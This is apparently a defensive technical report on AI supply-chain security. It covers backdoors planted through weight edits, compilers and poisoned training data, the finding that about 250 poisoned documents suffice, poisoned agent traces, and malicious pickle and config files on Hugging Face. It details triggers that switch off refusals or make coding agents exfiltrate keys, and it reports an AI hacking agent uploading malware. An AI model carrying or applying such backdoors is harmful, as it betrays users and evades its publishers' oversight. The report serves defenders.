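| Training data | The examples the model learns from | A signed copy of the dataset from before the change |
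| Training code | The training goal, the data filters or the model's structure | Review of the code by a colleague |
| Random seeds | The starting weights and the order of the examples | A rule that someone else picks the seeds in advance |
| Finished weights | Any number in the file | The hash of the last checkpoint, if the training system recorded it |
| Compiler | The program that runs the model | The same compilation on a trusted copy of the compiler |

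An insider can poison training data more easily than an outsider can. Outsiders can plant pages on the public web, but much of the fine-tuning data is private. An employee can also read the filters and write poisoned examples that will pass them.

A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, including the order in which the model sees its training examples. Researchers have planted backdoors in image models by reordering clean training data. A comparison table in *ImpNet* (2022), a paper on compiler attacks, gives this method an average attack success rate of 45.1%, with results from 16.2% to 91.0%. The same table lists 98.8% for backdoors that an attacker writes into the weights by hand. These figures come from separate experiments, so they are only roughly comparable. An insider who controls just the seed has less freedom than the researchers had, because the insider can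 choose only among the orders that some seed can produce. Goldwasser and co-authors have shown in theory that tampering with randomness can be enough to plant a backdoor in certain kinds of model.

The finished weights would be the obvious target for most insiders. Banerjee rates direct edits as a lower priority because they are fairly easy to detect, but bases that judgement on two crude examples. Setting weights to zero is easy to see, and adding random noise sharply raises the model's error compared with its logged checkpoints. A careful attacker would choose an edit that leaves ordinary performance almost unchanged.

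### Small edits to finished weights

Microsoft researchers planted backdoors in AI agents by changing as few as six neurons, the small computing units inside a model, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). The backdoor's trigger made an agent execute commands. *Trained to betray* (2026), by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, treats poisoned checkpoints and poisoned datasets as ways to run an attacker's code through a coding agent.

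The security company Pillar Security and Fujitsu's European research arm published a more detailed case. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, attacked a recent kind of model that has a built-in memory. Such a model stores a large table of learned values. When it reads a short sequence of words, it looks up the matching values and mixes them into its calculation. If e is the vector of values it has looked up and h is the state of its calculation so far, then, leaving out one smoothing step, the memory adds

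Δh = α · Wₒe, where α = σ( norm(h) · norm(Wₖe) / √d )

Here norm rescales a vector, d is the length of h, and σ maps its input to a number between 0 and 1. The result, α, is a gate that sets how much weight the memory gets. The matrices Wₒ and Wₖ are ordinary learned weights. An attacker who changes them can make the memory steer the model towards a chosen behaviour after one particular phrase and have almost no effect otherwise.

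To find suitable changes, the researchers trained only the memory's weights, using pairs of inputs that were identical except for the trigger. They rewarded the attacker's answer when the trigger was present and penalised any departure from the original model's predictions when it was absent.

The researchers first tried this on a small model of 14.2 million parameters that had to choose among five tools. The backdoor worked on 96.6% of triggered inputs and went off by mistake on 0.1% of clean ones. When they forced the gate shut over the trigger words, the backdoor's success rate fell to 0.32%, which showed that the attack worked through the memory.

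They then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. They changed 32.8 million of these, or 0.019%, and trained the model to stop refusing requests when a prompt contained the string "ZQV-7192". On 115 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, it gave a harmful answer 47.8% of the time with the trigger and 0.9% without. On 50 requests from AdvBench, a separately trained version did so 64.0% of the time with the trigger and never without. A person who reviewed all 165 triggered answers disagreed with the automatic grading in two cases.

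These success rates are moderate, but a secret phrase that works half the time is still dangerous because the attacker can usually try again. The AdvBench version answered 84 of 100 simple factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original. A drop that small could easily be chance, so a team that watched only test scores would have no reason to stop the release.

*BadEngram* describes an outsider who downloads an open model, alters it and passes it on. A publisher's signature defeats this attack. Fogel and colleagues built a checker that compares the files with a signed manifest. It accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the altered one, but they say it would miss a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it. An employee with permission to write to the model files could make the same edit before signing. At two bytes per weight, the changed weights would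 take up about 66 megabytes.

Hashes are a better defence against direct edits than Banerjee's error curves. If the training system records the hash of the final checkpoint somewhere the employee cannot change, comparing it with the hash of the checkpoint submitted for signing will reveal even a six-neuron edit. Banerjee suspects that developers in a hurry may skip such checks.

### Tampering in the compiler

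A compiler translates a model into machine code that runs efficiently on a particular chip. *ImpNet*, by Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues at Cambridge, showed that a compiler can add a backdoor to a model whose data, code and weights are all clean.

Their compiler adds a small part to the model's chain of calculations. This part scans each input for a fixed pattern of bits, which can be spread over the words of a sentence or the pixels of a picture. If it finds the pattern, it replaces the model's answer with the attacker's. In one demonstration, a model correctly labelled a picture of a tabby cat, but labelled it a lion after the researchers altered the picture in a way that people cannot see. The backdoor worked every time on both images and text, with no loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

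*ImpNet* also describes a search for its own backdoor in a compiled language model, using a standard program-analysis tool. The program's top-level structure was identical to the clean version's, and the backdoor had added about 600 lines to a part that already had 12,000. The paper concludes that finding such a backdoor in compiled code is intractable in general, though possible for someone who already knows the exact attack.

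Whether a publisher signs a backdoor inserted by a corrupted compiler depends on who compiles the model. If the publisher signs and releases plain weights and a user compiles them with the corrupted compiler, the signature is accurate, but the user still runs a backdoored program. If the publisher uses that compiler and signs the compiled model, it signs the backdoor too. Inspecting its own weights would not help because they are clean.

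Clifford and colleagues advise users of safety-critical models to refuse precompiled ones, along with proprietary compilers that nobody can check. Rebuilding is practical because compiling takes far less computation than training. If the process is reproducible, a second team can build the compiler from source code it has reviewed, compile the same weights and compare the machine code. Both teams would still get the same backdoor if the attacker slipped the change into the compiler's public source code and the reviewers missed it, though they can at least read source code, unlike weights.

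### What a second signer adds

A publisher could require two people to sign each model with separate keys, and users would reject any model without both signatures. The TanStack attacker would then have needed more than the one token in the workflow's memory.

The benefit has a limit, however, because neither person can tell by reading the weights whether they contain a backdoor. Suppose an attacker has a probability c of gaining control of any one signer, independently of the others. Suppose also that there is a probability u that someone has already tampered with the model before any signer sees it. The chance that users receive a tampered model with every required signature is

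- with one signer: u + (1 − u) · c
- with two signers: u + (1 − u) · c²

If u and c are both 1%, a second signer cuts the risk from 1.99% to 1.01%. A third cuts it to 1.00%, and adding more signers can't reduce it below 1%, because they would all be honestly signing the same bad files.

To reduce u, the second signer needs information that the first does not control. If the second signer signs whatever folder the first hands over, the second signature shows only that two people saw the same folder. The second signer would do better to get the final checkpoint's hash directly from the training system, repeat the packaging independently and sign only if the results agree. This would catch an employee who edited the weights after training, without either signer having to understand the weights, but it would not catch poisoned data or a corrupted training program.

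Das (2026), a security researcher at RUDRA Cybersecurity, argues that signing tools do not examine the contents of the weights they sign. Das inserted a 136-kilobyte backdoor into a Cisco security model and reported it to the company. Das says the altered model passes a byte-for-byte hash comparison, but this is true only if the publisher signs after the insertion or the manifest omits the added file. Das wants publishers to scan the weights and attach a description of the model's structure to the signature. A second signer who ran such a scan would add information to the extent that the scan works.

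Two-person control is more useful earlier, at the steps where people can read what they are approving. The newest version of SLSA lets a project record whether a second person reviewed each change to its source code, and users can refuse software without that record. A model publisher could require the same review for changes to training code, data filters, seeds and compiler settings. An insider would then have to get a malicious change past a colleague who understands it, or alter the weights directly and hope nobody compares the hashes.

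## How little poisoned training data is enough

An outsider can poison training data without a stolen token, write access to the weights or a colleague's approval, because the publisher collects the harmful examples itself, trains on them and signs the resulting model. How much this should worry users depends on how much poisoned data an attack needs. Few attackers could control 10% of the text used to train a large language model, but almost anyone could publish a few hundred web pages.

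### How a model learns a trigger

During training, a program adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the answer in each example. Suppose most examples pair an ordinary input x with a correct answer y, while a few contain the trigger t and the attacker's answer y*. Writing f for the model, the program tries to make this total small:

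Σ loss( f(x), y ) over the clean examples + Σ loss( f(x with t), y* ) over the poisoned examples

Total training error is lowest when the model gives the attacker's answer after the trigger and answers normally the rest of the time. A model that ignored the trigger would get every poisoned example wrong, and one that always gave the attacker's answer would get nearly everything else wrong. Training therefore tends towards weights that produce both behaviours, without anyone having to specify that the trigger matters. The clean data does little to undo the link between the trigger and the attacker's answer, because the trigger is rare and hardly any clean example contains it.

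A language model learns by predicting which text comes next, so the attacker can poison the coding assistant just by publishing files that put the target company's copyright notice before code with a security hole.

The idea goes back to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They added a bright pixel to the corner of some images of handwritten digits, gave those images false labels and trained a model on the mixture. The model misread nearly every digit that had the pixel, but its error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a customer who tested it on ordinary digits would have accepted it. An honest publisher with a poisoned dataset would likewise sign the model, because it scores well on tests that don't contain the trigger.

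Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker ran the training, and reported success when poisoned images made up 10% of the data. An outsider who can only plant material on the web could not poison that large a share of a modern dataset.

### How attackers can reach a training set

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, looked for ways to guarantee that planted material ends up in a dataset. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and one method was to buy domains on those lists that had lapsed. For $60 a year, the researchers could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

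"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" describes an experiment in which researchers bought six expired domains that had hosted images for each of the datasets they studied. They logged requests to these domains for six months, returning an error page instead of a picture, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test the effect of such an attack, they replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on this copy gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of trials.

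An attacker can also poison training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, which keep whatever was on a page when the snapshot program reached it. The program visited articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. They estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the English snapshot. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles would need about 3,800 edits, and Wikipedia would probably block the accounts long before then. Some smaller editions looked easier to poison, with estimates as high as 25.3%.

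Dataset maintainers have fixed part of this. After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing a hash of every image, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. But three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no such hashes. The check also discards a lot of good data, because even resizing an image changes its hash. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hash.

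General web crawls supply much of the text for language models, and nobody has a trusted earlier copy to compare them with. An attacker can put up new pages without hijacking anything, although a crawler may miss them or a filter may drop them.

### The 250-document result

Until 2025, researchers usually described poisoning as a percentage of the training data. This suggested that larger models were somewhat harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would need to supply more poisoned text to reach the same percentage. In 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues).

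The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing power. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

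Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger string, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was about as hard to guess as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They compared the models' output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts, and counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

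The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one but was no better protected. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after training on a similar number of poisoned documents.

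Souly and colleagues suggest this is partly because a larger model learns more from each example, which could offset any dilution of the poison by the extra clean text it reads. The trigger's rarity probably matters too, since extra clean text that never contains the trigger doesn't train the model to forget the backdoor.

A second set of experiments trained a model to switch from English to German. The researchers took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when they were packed densely into a few training steps, possibly because learning the trigger takes a minimum number of separate updates to the weights. An attacker whose pages are scattered through a web crawl gets the more efficient, spread-out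 arrangement without extra effort.

### From a count to a share

The poisoned documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

The largest model read 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share is therefore

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The table compares this with an attacker who must control 0.1% of the data, the share that Zhang and colleagues assumed in an earlier study.

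| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

If the attacker needed a fixed share, the last column would keep growing with the dataset. With a fixed count, the attacker's work stays the same while the defender has more text to search. Suppose a publisher pays people to read randomly chosen documents, and a fraction q of all documents is poisoned. The chance of finding at least one in k documents is

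P(found) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

which reaches one half when k is about 0.69 / q. If one document in a thousand is poisoned, reading 693 of them gives an even chance, however large the dataset is. Now take 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens. At roughly 1,000 tokens per document, the dataset has 260 million documents, and the readers need to get through about 720,000. For a dataset ten times larger, they need 7.2 million. They also have to recognise the poison when they see it, which is easy with gibberish and much harder with a subtle flaw in a code sample.

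Automatic filters do better because they can check every document. If a filter removes 60% of 250 poisoned documents, only 100 remain, and the attack failed with that number in the experiments. The attacker can respond by planting 250 / (1 − r) documents, where r is the fraction the filter removes, so that 250 get through. That is 625 documents for a 60% filter and 25,000 for a 99% filter. A good filter is therefore worth having, but an attacker who can generate pages automatically may still manage 25,000. The gibberish documents would probably have been easy to filter out, but Souly and colleagues did not test this because they placed the documents in the training data themselves.

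### From gibberish to harmful behaviour

Gibberish is a nuisance and is easy to recognize as a bad answer. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during the main training run. A model at that stage doesn't yet refuse harmful requests, so they couldn't have tested whether a trigger switched refusals off.

The researchers instead used fine-tuning to test whether a trigger could make a model comply with harmful requests. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on harmful questions paired with refusals and on poisoned examples, in which a harmful question containing the trigger was paired with a harmful answer. They also varied the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. As before, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. One model they examined closely, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with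 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused all of them when it was absent.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, behaved similarly. For the switch to German, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The researchers fitted an equation to these results, in which s is the attack success rate, n the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

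s = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving for β gives

β = [ ln ln(n/2) − ln ln(1/s) ] / ln(1/0.9)

Dataset size enters the equation only through the logarithm of a logarithm, so an attacker needs about five more poisoned examples when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The equation is less reliable for the total number of poisoned examples needed. As printed, it predicts 80% success with 32 to 37, well below what the experiments required. The researchers warn that many other equations would fit the same data points.

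The largest gap in the study is what happens after the poisoning, because the team did not follow one attack from planted documents through a realistic training process to a finished assistant. The German backdoor slowly faded when they continued training on clean data. As a stand-in for safety training, they also trained models to answer German questions in English. Training on 50 to 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a similar treatment nearly removed it from the open model. Other researchers have found backdoors that survive safety training, especially in larger models.

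The stand-in for safety training also favoured the defender somewhat, because it trained directly against the planted behaviour. Real safety training does the same for a backdoor that switches off refusals. It probably does much less against a backdoor that makes a coding assistant add a security hole when working on one company's files, since few developers would think to train against that.

It is also unclear whether the result holds for much larger models. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, while the open Qwen model in the *BadEngram* attack has 176 billion. The number of poisoned examples needed stayed about the same from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, so it is reasonable to expect that larger models would also need few. But the figure of 250 was measured for one simple behaviour, and a behaviour that depends on context, such as adding a flaw that fits the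 surrounding code, may take more examples.

### Poisoned data for AI agents

An agent is a model that acts through other software, for example by browsing websites or looking up a customer's order. Developers often train agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to plant a backdoor in such an agent. Two poison the traces, and the third poisons the model the developer starts from.

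In the direct attack, the attacker supplies some of the traces. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* gives the example of someone who contributes poisoned examples to an open-source dataset that developers trust. In the web version of the experiment, the trigger was an invisible element on a page, and the poisoned trace showed the agent responding by sending the user's request to an outside address. Poisoning 2% of the traces was enough to make agents leak user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger appeared. In the customer-service experiment, which used 4,000 clean traces, 2% would be about 80 traces, close to the number of examples GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn to switch languages.

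The second attack poisons the training data without the attacker editing the dataset directly. Developers often have a strong "teacher" model perform tasks and then train a smaller model on the teacher's traces. The researchers hid instructions in web pages and in tool output that looked like a compliance log. The teacher followed the instructions, and its bad actions became training examples for the smaller model.

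| Test | Poisoned share of traces | Tasks completed before fine-tuning | Tasks completed after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service (Qwen 2.5 7B) | 5% | 22.6% | 43.8% | 100% |
| Web browsing (Llama 3.1 8B) | 2.3% | 0.6% | 16.3% | 91.7% |

Boisvert and colleagues emphasise that the backdoored agents performed better on their tasks than the originals. The gain probably comes from the clean traces, since the comparison is with a model that had not been fine-tuned. The source of the gain matters little to the attacker, because a developer who expects fine-tuning to help and sees that it has helped has no reason to hold back the release.

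For the third attack, the researchers fine-tuned a model on data that was 50% poisoned, then gave it to a developer who trained it further on only clean data. After thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in customer service and nearly always in web browsing. Souly and colleagues observed fading, but in this test the attacker controlled the whole first stage and could use any amount of poison. The clean examples also taught the agent to do its tasks and contained nothing that opposed the leak.

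Screening the traces before training didn't help. The researchers tried two guardrail models, which flag unsafe text, and neither flagged poisoned traces more often than clean ones. The leak was an ordinary-looking request to an outside service, harmful only because the user hadn't asked for it. Results were erratic when a stronger model checked each action as the agent worked. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action in web browsing with no false alarms, but in customer service it caught none and raised false alarms 89% of the time.

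### Cheap backdoors in coding models

Coding agents are an attractive target because they run commands on a programmer's machine. Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft say the danger lies in post-training, the stages after the main training run.

slabb, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, describes a demonstration that the security company ProjectDiscovery published in October 2026. For less than $50, its researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They started from a public dataset of 113,000 conversations in which a model uses software tools. They then connected the model to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, where it handled ordinary requests normally. When a prompt contained the phrase "bonsoir, Elliot", the model called a tool that fetched a script from the researchers' own address. The script uploaded private login keys and files of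 stored passwords from the folder where the agent was working.

The backdoor involved about 43 million trainable parameters, 0.6% of the model, mostly in its later layers. Setting those in the later layers to zero only reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 77%, so a defender could not have removed it by deleting them.

According to *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, one small fine-tune per model planted the same backdoor in five open models, including one with 32 billion parameters. The trigger was a concept, which the model had to recognise from many small cues. Such a trigger is harder to train than a fixed phrase like "bonsoir, Elliot", but it leaves no unusual string for a publisher to find when filtering its training data.

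These demonstrations show that a harmful backdoor is cheap to insert and works in a real coding tool. Because the attackers ran the fine-tuning themselves, they give little evidence of how few pages an outsider would need to plant. The best evidence on harmful behaviour for an attacker who can only add data comes from the fine-tuning experiments, where tens of examples to about a hundred were enough.

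### Signing data that is already poisoned

Signing a dataset, as supporters of provenance recommend, helps only against poison that arrives after someone has computed the hashes.

| How the poison arrives | Does a signed dataset reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The attacker buys a domain after the maintainer has hashed its images | Yes, if the downloader checks the hashes |
| Someone adds examples to the stored dataset after signing | Yes |
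| The attacker's page is already online when the crawler first visits | No |
| The attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before the snapshot | No |
| A contributor submits poisoned examples for fine-tuning | No |
| Hidden instructions mislead a teacher model while it records traces | No |

The first case depends on hashing the data promptly. The makers of the image dataset COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect it. Carlini and colleagues found that, on the day the dataset was released, anyone could have bought control of 0.1% of the images for under $1,000, because some domains had expired by then. If the makers had waited until that day to download the images again and hash them, they could have certified an attacker's images.

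In the last four cases, the signed record is accurate, and it treats 250 bad documents among 260 million exactly like the rest.

A detailed record can still help someone look for poison. Carlini and colleagues checked two datasets for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack by looking for sites whose images had changed and whose domains had a new owner. In the smaller dataset they found one match, a domain reseller that served advertisements in place of the pictures. They found nothing malicious in a sample from the larger one. They could run this search only because they had the original images, or numerical summaries of them, to compare with. A publisher that recorded the address, date and hash of every document could run the same search on text. That search would find a hijacked tutorial site, but not one the attacker had built from scratch.

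Records of the training data are most useful once someone has found a poisoned document. The other poisoned documents probably share its trigger or source, and the publisher can search the records for both. Removing them from the dataset doesn't remove the backdoor from the model, so the publisher also has to retrain it. If the documents were used in the main training run, that may mean repeating months of work. Fine-tuning takes much less work to repeat. If each contributor signed their own batch of fine-tuning examples, the publisher can drop one person's batch and run that stage again.

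## Whether malicious code in model files can be ruled out

An attacker who gets into a publisher's folder before signing can add a payload to one of the model's files without training anything. Defenders have a better chance against payloads than against poisoned data, because the people who design file formats and loading software can decide what is allowed to run. They have largely blocked payloads in the weights, but attackers can still use the other files in the model's folder in several ways.

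### How a pickle runs code

Many models built with PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework, store their weights as pickles, which are small programs. Python loads a pickle with a stack machine, which reads one instruction at a time and keeps intermediate results in a pile, adding and removing items at the top. Most instructions put a number or a piece of text on the pile, but one looks up a function by name and another calls it.

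The table steps through a complete pickle, 29 bytes long, that calls Python's harmless print function.

| Instruction in the file | What Python does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| c builtins print | Looks up the function print and adds it | print |
| ( | Adds a marker | print, marker |
| S 'hello' | Adds the text | print, marker, 'hello' |
| t | Groups everything above the marker into a set of arguments | print, ('hello') |
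| R | Calls print with those arguments and keeps the result | None |
| . | Stops and returns the top item | empty |

Loading this file prints "hello" on the user's screen. Pickles can call functions because Python often has to call one to rebuild a complicated object. PyTorch's own pickles, for example, call functions that rebuild blocks of weights. But an attacker can replace print with a function that runs system commands. The same six steps then start a program with all the user's permissions, before the user has given the model any input.

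Signing leaves the malicious call in the file unchanged. If nobody alters the file afterwards, it passes verification. Verification doesn't execute the call, because hashing only reads the file's bytes. Python executes it when the user loads the verified file.

A pickle's code can also alter the model as it loads, an attack that Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) calls Sleepy Pickle. The altered weights exist only in memory, so the file on disk still matches its signed hash, and someone who examined the stored weights would find nothing wrong.

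### Malicious pickles on Hugging Face

In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models with working payloads on Hugging Face, after discarding false alarms. PyTorch models made up 95% of them, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* attributes most of the payloads to researchers and bounty hunters who wanted to see whether they could run code, for example by opening the calculator on a Mac, so the count overstates the number of criminals.

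JFrog was more worried about a model whose pickle opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere type commands on the victim's machine. It connected to an address on a South Korean research network, so researchers may have been behind this one too. JFrog set up a decoy machine with fake secrets and let it connect to that address. The connection dropped after a day without anyone sending a command. Hugging Face's scanner marked dangerous pickles as "unsafe" but did not stop anyone from downloading them.

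A year later ReversingLabs, another security company, found two models that the scanner had not marked. Both contained a reverse shell. Their maker had compressed them in the 7z format instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP, which probably explains why the scanner missed them. ReversingLabs called the technique "nullifAI". PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the 7z files, so the models look more like a test than a serious attempt to infect people. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report and improved the scanner.

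The improvements did not end the problem. In March 2026 someone uploaded a malicious pickle posing as Qwen2, a popular Chinese language model. It stayed up for at least three days and was downloaded 108 times. halaali198 writes in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* that each of the hub's scanners either reported "No issue" or had not yet checked the file. Rapid7 has found attackers using pickled models on the hub to install remote access trojans, which give an outsider control of a computer and are hard to explain as research.

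Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog count of 400 malicious models among more than a million on the hub, or less than 0.04%. That count includes only models with payloads that JFrog's scanners recognised.

### Why lists of forbidden functions fail

Hugging Face used a tool called Picklescan, which compares the functions a pickle calls with a list of dangerous ones. Let F be the set of functions that the file calls, B the forbidden list, and D the set of all functions on the user's machine that an attacker could use to run code. The scanner passes the file when

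F ∩ B = ∅

Checking a model file against a list of dangerous functions can rule out malicious code only if the list is complete. Nobody can write a complete list, because each Python package that a user installs adds more functions, and many of them can start other programs indirectly. An attacker needs only one dangerous function that is missing from the list. JFrog demonstrated this by uploading a model that used runpy, a standard Python module for running other Python code, and the hub showed no warning. ReversingLabs notes that researchers at Checkmarx found more functions missing from the list.

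A complete list of dangerous functions would not be enough either, because the scanner must also read the file the way Python does. Picklescan checked that a whole pickle was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, whereas Python runs each instruction as it reaches it. The two nullifAI files had their payload at the beginning and broken data after it, so Python would run the payload before reaching the broken data.

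To test the difference, ReversingLabs made a pickle that wrote a short text file to disk. Picklescan flagged it correctly. The researchers then inserted a single byte just before the final stop instruction, which made the pickle invalid. This time, Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function. Python also reported an error, but only after writing the text file. Hugging Face has since fixed this fault in the scanner.

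Scanning takes little effort and stops careless attackers, so a hub has good reason to do it. But a clean scan gives a publisher about to sign a release only weak evidence that the files contain no malicious code. Someone who has broken into the release process can run the same public scanner on the payload beforehand and keep changing it until it passes.

### Restricting what a file can do

A stronger remedy than forbidding certain functions is for the loading software to allow only a short list of functions and refuse any file that calls others. Loading is then safe as long as the list contains no dangerous functions. People can check this because rebuilding a model's weights takes only a few functions.

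PyTorch calls this weights-only loading and has used it by default since version 2.6. A weights-only loader would stop at the first instruction of the 29-byte pickle, because print is not among the functions that weights need. It would do so even though print is harmless, and even if a publisher had signed the file. The restriction can itself have bugs. Earlier versions had a flaw, fixed in 2.6, that let a specially made file run code with the restriction switched on.

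Hugging Face's safetensors format goes further by leaving out function calls altogether. The file starts with the length of its header, written in 8 bytes. The header lists each block of weights with its name, number type, shape and position, and the numbers follow. A block of 2 × 2 numbers at 4 bytes each takes up 16 bytes. If the header is h bytes long and the blocks take up b₁, …, bₙ bytes, the file must have exactly this length:

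8 + h + b₁ + … + bₙ

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, points out that the safetensors loader rejects a file whose blocks do not fill it exactly, so an attacker cannot append a program.

An attacker can still hide a program in a model's weights. EvilModel (2021) hid malware in the least significant bits of the weights, with little effect on the model's results. But a loader that only copies numbers into memory will never run the malware. To extract and start it, the attacker needs other code running on the victim's machine, which means they have already broken in.

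Restricted loading therefore removes the payload that runs when someone opens the weights. The gate that Tan and colleagues propose would block pickles even from trusted publishers, and a user can do the same with little loss because most publishers now offer safetensors files.

Older pickles still need converting, and a converter has to load the pickle first, which runs any payload on the converter's machine. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how the security company HiddenLayer used a malicious PyTorch model to attack the service that converts models on Hugging Face. A publisher that builds on somebody else's pickle faces the same danger in its own release process, where a payload could alter the new weights or steal a signing token. The publisher should run the conversion on an isolated machine with weights-only loading.

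### Program files called from a configuration

A weights file does not contain the steps of the model's calculation, so the loading software needs code for the model's architecture. Hugging Face's Transformers library includes code for common architectures. For a new one, the publisher can include Python files in the model's folder and name them in a configuration file, config.json. Transformers is supposed to run those files only if the user has turned on the trust_remote_code setting.

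Attackers now exploit that setting. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories, under seven accounts, that posed as small Qwen2 test models. The campaign began in September 2026. The most popular repository contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner and disguised it as a system process. It had 28,412 downloads by 28 October.

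Two commercial scanners on the hub, from Protect AI and JFrog, missed the malicious code because they looked for known malware and risky file formats, and this was new code in an ordinary Python file. Pluto warns that a download does not necessarily mean an infection. It estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, which suggests far fewer than 28,000 active machines.

JFrog found a stranger case on 24 November. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent built for hacking had uploaded a fake Llama model, directed by someone whom JFrog could not identify. The upload had the same credential-stealing code in three places:

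- Python files named in config.json
- two malicious pickles
- a chat template, the small script that formats a conversation for the model

The payload first ran on the agent's own machine, 14 seconds after the upload, and published the agent's own keys and database password.

Weights-only loading would have blocked the pickles, and the restricted environment Transformers uses to process templates would have blocked the template. Neither protects a user who has turned on trust_remote_code. Five hours later the same account uploaded a model containing only Python files, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The company disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

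Leaving trust_remote_code off is sound advice, but for a time Transformers could still be made to download and run code with the setting off. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* describes a flaw that let a single entry in config.json do this. The vulnerable versions had 232 million downloads in about six months. The flaw also required an optional package with about 1.7 million downloads in that period, so the number of exposed machines was probably much smaller than 232 million. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in March 2026. The library now asks for the user's consent before it loads such code, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026).

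Other libraries had similar faults:

- GCVE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) records a case in Transformers where a model's own configuration overrode the user's refusal to run remote code.
- Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, report flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, which people install about 200,000 times a day. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, traces them to one cause: the library checked for custom code at one moment and loaded the code at another, so what it loaded could differ from what it had checked. The fix moved the check to the point of loading.
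- Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, found that malicious metadata in a model file could run code through libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple.

Developers have fixed the Transformers and diffusers flaws, but people are slow to update. Nearly three months after the Transformers fix that Pluto describes, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

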